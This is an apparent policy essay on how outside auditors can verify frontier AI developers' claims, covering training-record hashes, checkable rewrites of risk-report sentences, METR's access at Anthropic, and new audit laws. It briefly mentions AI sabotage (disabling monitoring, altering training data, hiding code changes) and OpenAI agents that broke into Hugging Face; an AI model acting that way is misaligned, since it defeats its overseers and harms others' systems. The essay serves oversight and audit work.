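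Interviews work best once the verifier has read the log and knows what to ask about. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors need access to people above all. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. The verifier should ask early for a list of staff and contractors, including those who leave during the run. It should also ask the developer to preserve emails and test results, since claims about what a company knew depend on them.

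If nobody asked for anything before training, a verifier can still test the finished model, interview staff and replay the training record. A successful replay then shows that the declared data could have produced the weights, but a forged record might also pass. On the first day of verification, the verifier should have the developer hash everything it holds, so that the verifier can at least detect later changes.

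### Three published sentences, rewritten

One of these sentences comes from a model card and two come from risk reports, in which a developer argues that the dangers of its models are acceptably low.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that the company filtered out "certain harmful" data. A checkable version for a future model would be:

*Before pre-training, we published hashes of filter F and of the filtered dataset. No document in the declared run triggers F. An auditor tested F on 300 relevant texts that we had not seen, and it caught 297.*

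The new version drops the word "harmful". Readers learn how F did on 300 texts, and even among texts of that kind, F could be missing up to about 2.6% (at 95% confidence). The new version also covers only the declared run, not what the model learned in later fine-tuning.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

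The public sentence also doesn't specify what had sped up. METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the overall acceleration. If the same share applies to the index, AI alone would give a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. A developer could have either number in mind. A better sentence would be:

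*From October 2025 to July 2026, scores on index A rose r times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of a to b. We registered the analysis script in advance and applied it to every model in our register, released or not.*

This doesn't cover the cause of the speed-up or any progress that benchmarks miss. The script has to come first because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. The interval matters too because METR's main one ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark scores alone couldn't show whether the factor was above or below 2.

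The third sentence concerns sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for two of its models. A checkable replacement might be:

*An auditor drew 3,000 of the model's work sessions at random from our June log. Two reviewers found none in which the model disabled monitoring, altered training data or hid a change to code.*

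This rewrite loses the most of the original claim, because it replaces a forecast about catastrophe with a count of past events. Even if a check of 3,000 sessions found no bad ones, up to 0.1% of all sessions could still be bad. The developer would also have to show that the log was complete.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that checking companies' claims is the right priority. She writes that these claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses and gather evidence. This is a fair objection to relying on rewritten sentences, since a developer could publish ten checkable claims and leave out the most important one. An auditor should be free to add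 questions to the list.

### What outsiders can reach in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closer to training records than most outside work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute by domain, and forecasts for a future model.

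These are summaries of training, so a verifier can't replay them. METR could compare the figures with one another and question the people who produced them, but it had to trust that Anthropic had calculated them from complete records. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check was the part of the plan most like an audit of a compute claim.

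The access still made a difference. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A second arrangement began in October 2026, when six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The pledge behind it, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, on paper covers training pipelines as well as finished models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic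 socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that auditors who share an office with staff tend to become part of the company.

Commitments would reduce this problem while keeping the embedded team in place. If the team published a hash of the training log every day, a different auditor could later check the same record without relying on the first team's friendships or judgement.

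Other companies have made vaguer promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 and agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have no deadline for finishing an audit, and none of the dated commitments mentions training records. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells such audits, but the accord does leave these terms undefined, so a company could meet its commitment either by having auditors read its policies or by giving them its logs.

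State laws mostly concern documents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage risk and lets government bodies check these disclosures. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers.

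According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), California's legislature has also passed SB 813, which would have the state certify independent organisations to test frontier models.

| Arrangement | Timing | What outsiders reach |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | Published November 2026 | Training measurements and staff |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Since October 2026 | Training pipelines, if Anthropic keeps its pledge |
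| Auditors under the White House accord | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Safety controls; nothing specified about training records |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Documents and incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | Documents and incident reports |
| Annual audits (Illinois) | From 2028 | Depends on the scope of each audit |
| SB 813 (California) | Certification by 1 January 2028 | Models |

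If the Illinois auditors mainly compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, they will need training records only where the framework includes commitments about training. An auditor who starts in January 2028 will be examining models trained in 2027 or earlier. Unless developers begin publishing hashes before those training runs, the first auditors will be too late to get most of the items in the "before" table.

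Reviewing documents is still useful for finding weak arguments, although it can't detect a false entry in a training log. For example, METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

### The dispute over cost and secrecy

Stan reports that the inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators spent them on a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free credits. Developers can afford such sums more easily than auditors can, but an auditor who depends on a developer's credits has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

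Secrecy is the harder problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that compute and training information is commercially sensitive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that it could speed up other developers. This is partly a safety argument, since publishing a method for faster progress would help all competing developers.

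Auditors can also leak the information they receive. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. In May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most restricted projects (METR, 2026), but a full training record, with weights and data, would be a far more valuable target than interview notes.

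Cotra argues that evaluators should publish their evidence, because if they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and other companies can't copy what works. METR wrote that the redactions made the public rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, so its silence about a redaction would be weak evidence that the redaction was justified.

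Amodei has said that Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Someone has to check that, and METR has shown one way to do it. Reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged whether each of the five redactions fitted its stated reason. It thought publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm, and the public would have learned little more about the risk. In the November assessment, by contrast, the redactions covered most of the evidence that mattered.

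Both sides' reasons mainly concern what the public may see. They give a developer little reason not to publish padded hashes, which reveal nothing about how it trains. They count more against handing over the full record, but the auditor could examine it on guarded machines and take out only the results.

Anthropic and METR could also publish a hash of the redacted evidence now and release the evidence itself in two years, when competitors would gain less from it. Outsiders could then judge METR's conclusions against the evidence it had, but this would be too late to affect decisions about the models in question.
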